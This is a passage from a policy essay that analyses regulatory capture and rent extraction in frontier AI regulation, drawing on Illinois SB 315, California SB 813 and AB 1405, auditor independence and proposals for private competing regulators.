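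A cap on fines doesn't limit a regulator's other threats. The European Commission, for example, can order a company to withdraw a model, which could cost the company far more than any fine. Appeals reduce what a regulator can collect through such threats, because a company that expects to win in court won't pay much to avoid a penalty.

Who gets the money also matters. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and the proceeds go into a fund in the attorney general's name. This gives the office an incentive to seek penalties, similar to that of the police departments McChesney describes, which kept the assets they seized. The incentive is weak at $1 million but would be much stronger if Illinois's fines were as large as Europe's.

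The main argument for discretion is that AI changes quickly. Illinois counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, which should cover the reasoning models that some earlier laws missed. But the law wouldn't cover a developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing. The state's emergency management agency can't change the threshold, but from 2029 it has to recommend any changes to the legislature in a yearly report. This process is slow, and legislators could still demand something in return for updating the threshold, but the agency couldn't.

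Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a much more powerful regulator. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes his proposal for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests. If the dangers are as serious as he believes, that power may be worth the extra opportunity for rent extraction. Publishing the pass mark in advance would limit the agency's discretion, but developers could then train their models to pass the test, and the agency would still have to use its judgement about new dangers.

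### Several regulators

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) argues that dividing powers among regulators limits each one's discretion and makes capture harder. In the paper's model, each regulator learns a different part of what the company wants to hide.

Congress can offer a smaller reward when two agencies hold the same evidence. In the earlier example, a developer could pay an agency up to $20 million to stay silent, so Congress had to offer the agency at least that much to report what it knew. If a second agency has the same evidence and the first to report gets the reward, the developer must pay each agency at least as much as the reward to keep both silent. It has only $20 million to divide between them, so it cannot afford to do this if the reward is above $10 million.

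Illinois offers no such reward, but it requires developers to report serious safety incidents to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. Either office can pass the report on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, so a developer that wanted to suppress it would have to persuade both offices not to share it.

Splitting powers backfires when each regulator can block a release on its own, because each may then make its own demands, as in Shleifer and Vishny's theory of uncoordinated permits. Illinois tries to avoid duplicate demands by barring its cities from regulating frontier models and letting developers comply by following a federal rule, if the agency has designated that rule as equivalent and it requires independent audits. A second regulator also needs its own experts, and AI agencies already struggle to hire them.

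### Who picks and pays the auditor

If an outside auditor finds a violation and the public can read about it, an official can no longer sell silence. Three state laws passed in 2026 rely on such auditors:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main provision | Yearly audits of large frontier developers | State designates "independent verification organizations" | State registry of AI auditors |
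| Compulsory? | Yes, from 2028 | No | Auditors must register from 2029 to do audits needed for compliance with state law |
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The company, if it wants an assessment | Not specified |
| Who pays? | The developer | The assessed company may pay market rates | The auditor may accept reasonable fees |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits. California's September laws didn't change that, but an analyst quoted by MLex (2026) sees them as a first step towards future requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

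The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act, including the safety framework the developer wrote. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the act doesn't stop a developer from replacing its auditor after a harsh report. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and values each year's profit at 80 per cent of the previous year's. Its future contracts are then worth $4 million to it. If it expects a harsh report to lose it those contracts, it has a strong reason to be lenient, even though this year's fee is safe.

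The state could instead assign auditors by lottery and pay them from a fund. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering the act, so it could collect audit fees the same way. A lottery would be better than letting an official choose, because auditors might bribe the official to get a lucrative contract. The lottery would work only if there were enough competent auditors, and many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to.

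California's registry addresses some of these connections. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't review their own work, negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit, or assign anyone who had a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law dropped this ban, so the prospect of a job there soon after the audit can still influence an auditor.

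The publication requirement is also weak. Illinois requires developers to publish the audit report within 30 days, but they can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction. Under a framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026, the evaluator would publish its own review and say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. This would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, although the developer would still hire the evaluator.

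### Private regulators that compete

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers could choose among several private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. A developer that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead propose "regulatory markets", in which the government would require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The government would set the outcomes, and the regulators would compete over how to achieve them.

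Both proposals make extraction harder. A private regulator that demanded a favour would lose the developer to a competing regulator, and an industry that wanted to slow AI down would have to lobby several regulators instead of one. Private regulators could also pay experts more than a government agency can.

One objection to private regulators is that developers will choose the mildest one. A private regulator would have only about five large customers, so losing one might take away a fifth of its income. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", and the government could withdraw a lax regulator's licence, but it would first have to notice that the regulator was lax. Suppose mild oversight raises the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. There is still about a 95 per cent chance that nothing will have happened after ten years. The government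 would therefore have to judge the private regulators' methods, which takes expertise it often lacks.

California's SB 813, sponsored by Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, began closer to his idea. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a private body had certified. The attorney general would have designated the certifiers. If immunity saved a developer $50 million in expected damages, the developer would have paid up to $50 million for a certificate, and certifiers would have paid a lot for the right to issue one.

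The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. A certificate is therefore worth less to developers, so officials and auditors can charge less for it and developers have less reason to get one.

### Disclosure and limits on payments

Disclosure lets voters and rivals respond to a lobby's payments to an official, though it doesn't stop the payments. It could also make bargains easier to enforce, since an official can check public records to see whether a donor kept a promise. Donation records don't show whether an official has threatened a company. To detect threats, the law would have to make officials record what they ask of companies, and some would evade the rule by asking by telephone.

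Disclosure of ownership may matter more if the government takes shares in AI developers. Illinois requires a privately held large developer to list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. The 5 per cent government stake in OpenAI that Altman reportedly suggested would probably have to be listed. The threshold for a publicly traded company is 50 per cent, so a stake like the government's 9.9 per cent of Intel would not have to be listed.

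Limits on payments reduce extraction more than they reduce capture. In the strictness example, the regulator wants a rule of 10, and two opposed lobbies pay it 36 between them. Suppose no lobby can pay more than 8, and the lobbies' offers are truthful up to that limit. The regulator can't get more than 8 by siding with either lobby, so the two lobbies need to pay only slightly less than 8 in total to keep the rule at 10. The regulator's rent falls by almost four-fifths.

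An unopposed lenient lobby would pay just 9 to move the rule from 10 to 7. With a payment limit of 8, it could still move the rule to about 7.2. The limit would have to be much lower to prevent capture.

Lobbies can also get around a limit by paying for advertisements, offering jobs or praising an official in public. In an all-pay contest, a limit can increase total spending by making the two sides more equal. Higher pay restrained candidates in laboratory experiments, but it is less likely to restrain appointed regulators.

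### A funded voice for the public

If the people who want strict rules have no lobby, the government could fund one. An organisation that bid against the lenient lobby would bring the rule in the strictness example back to 10, but it would also enrich the regulator. A better choice would be an advocate who can present evidence and go to court but can't pay officials.

Suppose such an advocate doubles the regulator's loss from departing from a rule of 10. An unopposed lenient lobby would then move the rule to 8 instead of 7, which reduces the policy change by a third. The lobby would make a payment of 8, which only covers the regulator's loss, so the regulator would earn no rent.

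Someone still has to choose the advocate and decide what the public wants, which is difficult when the public disagrees. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have created a commission with seats for civil society, workers, academics and businesses. The governor would have appointed five of the seven members, and so could have favoured some groups over others. The final law has no commission and gives no group a vote. It requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, so rivals can correct each other's claims, and the state must report the groups' findings to the legislature.

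### Reducing the disagreement

Galiani and colleagues suggest that governments could fight corruption not only through audits and better pay but also by reducing conflict between groups. In the strictness example, moving each lobby's goal halfway towards the regulator's would cut the rent from 36 to 9. One way to reduce conflict is to exempt or compensate the people a rule hurts most. For instance, start-ups have less reason to fight SB 315 because its audits and fees apply only to large developers.

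Some ways of reducing conflict require a powerful government, which may have more opportunities to extract rents. Galiani and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off for ambitious social reforms. A single AI agency strong enough to impose a settlement on developers and safety groups would also be more valuable to whoever controlled it.

The proposed auditors would go to the most intense conflicts and examine officials, whereas the auditors in Illinois examine companies. For AI, they might start with export permissions, government contracts and decisions to delay a model, where one developer's loss can be another's gain. But if all auditors went to the most intense disputes, nobody would examine the decisions on which every organised lobby agreed, where capture is most likely.

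A settlement between developers can stop a regulator from profiting from their dispute but leave others worse off. Suppose two large developers disagree about testing, but each would gain 8 from a licensing rule that start-ups can't afford to meet. The rule would cost start-ups and their customers 20. If the developers settle their dispute and lobby together for the rule, the regulator can no longer profit from their rivalry, just as it earned nothing from allied lobbies. But the rule would cost start-ups and their customers 4 more than the developers' combined gain of 16.

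A bill's popularity doesn't help much in spotting this. California's Senate passed an early version of SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 and the final, voluntary version by 37 to 0. The changes may have met reasonable objections or given opponents what they wanted. But Illinois passed compulsory audits by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

When he signed the Illinois bill, Governor JB Pritzker blamed capture for the lack of a similar federal law. The Daily Herald quotes him as saying that many in Washington are "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". Developers could also capture regulation by agreeing on rules that only they can afford. SB 315 is unlikely to be an example of this, since a start-up doesn't have to pay for an audit until its revenue passes $500 million.
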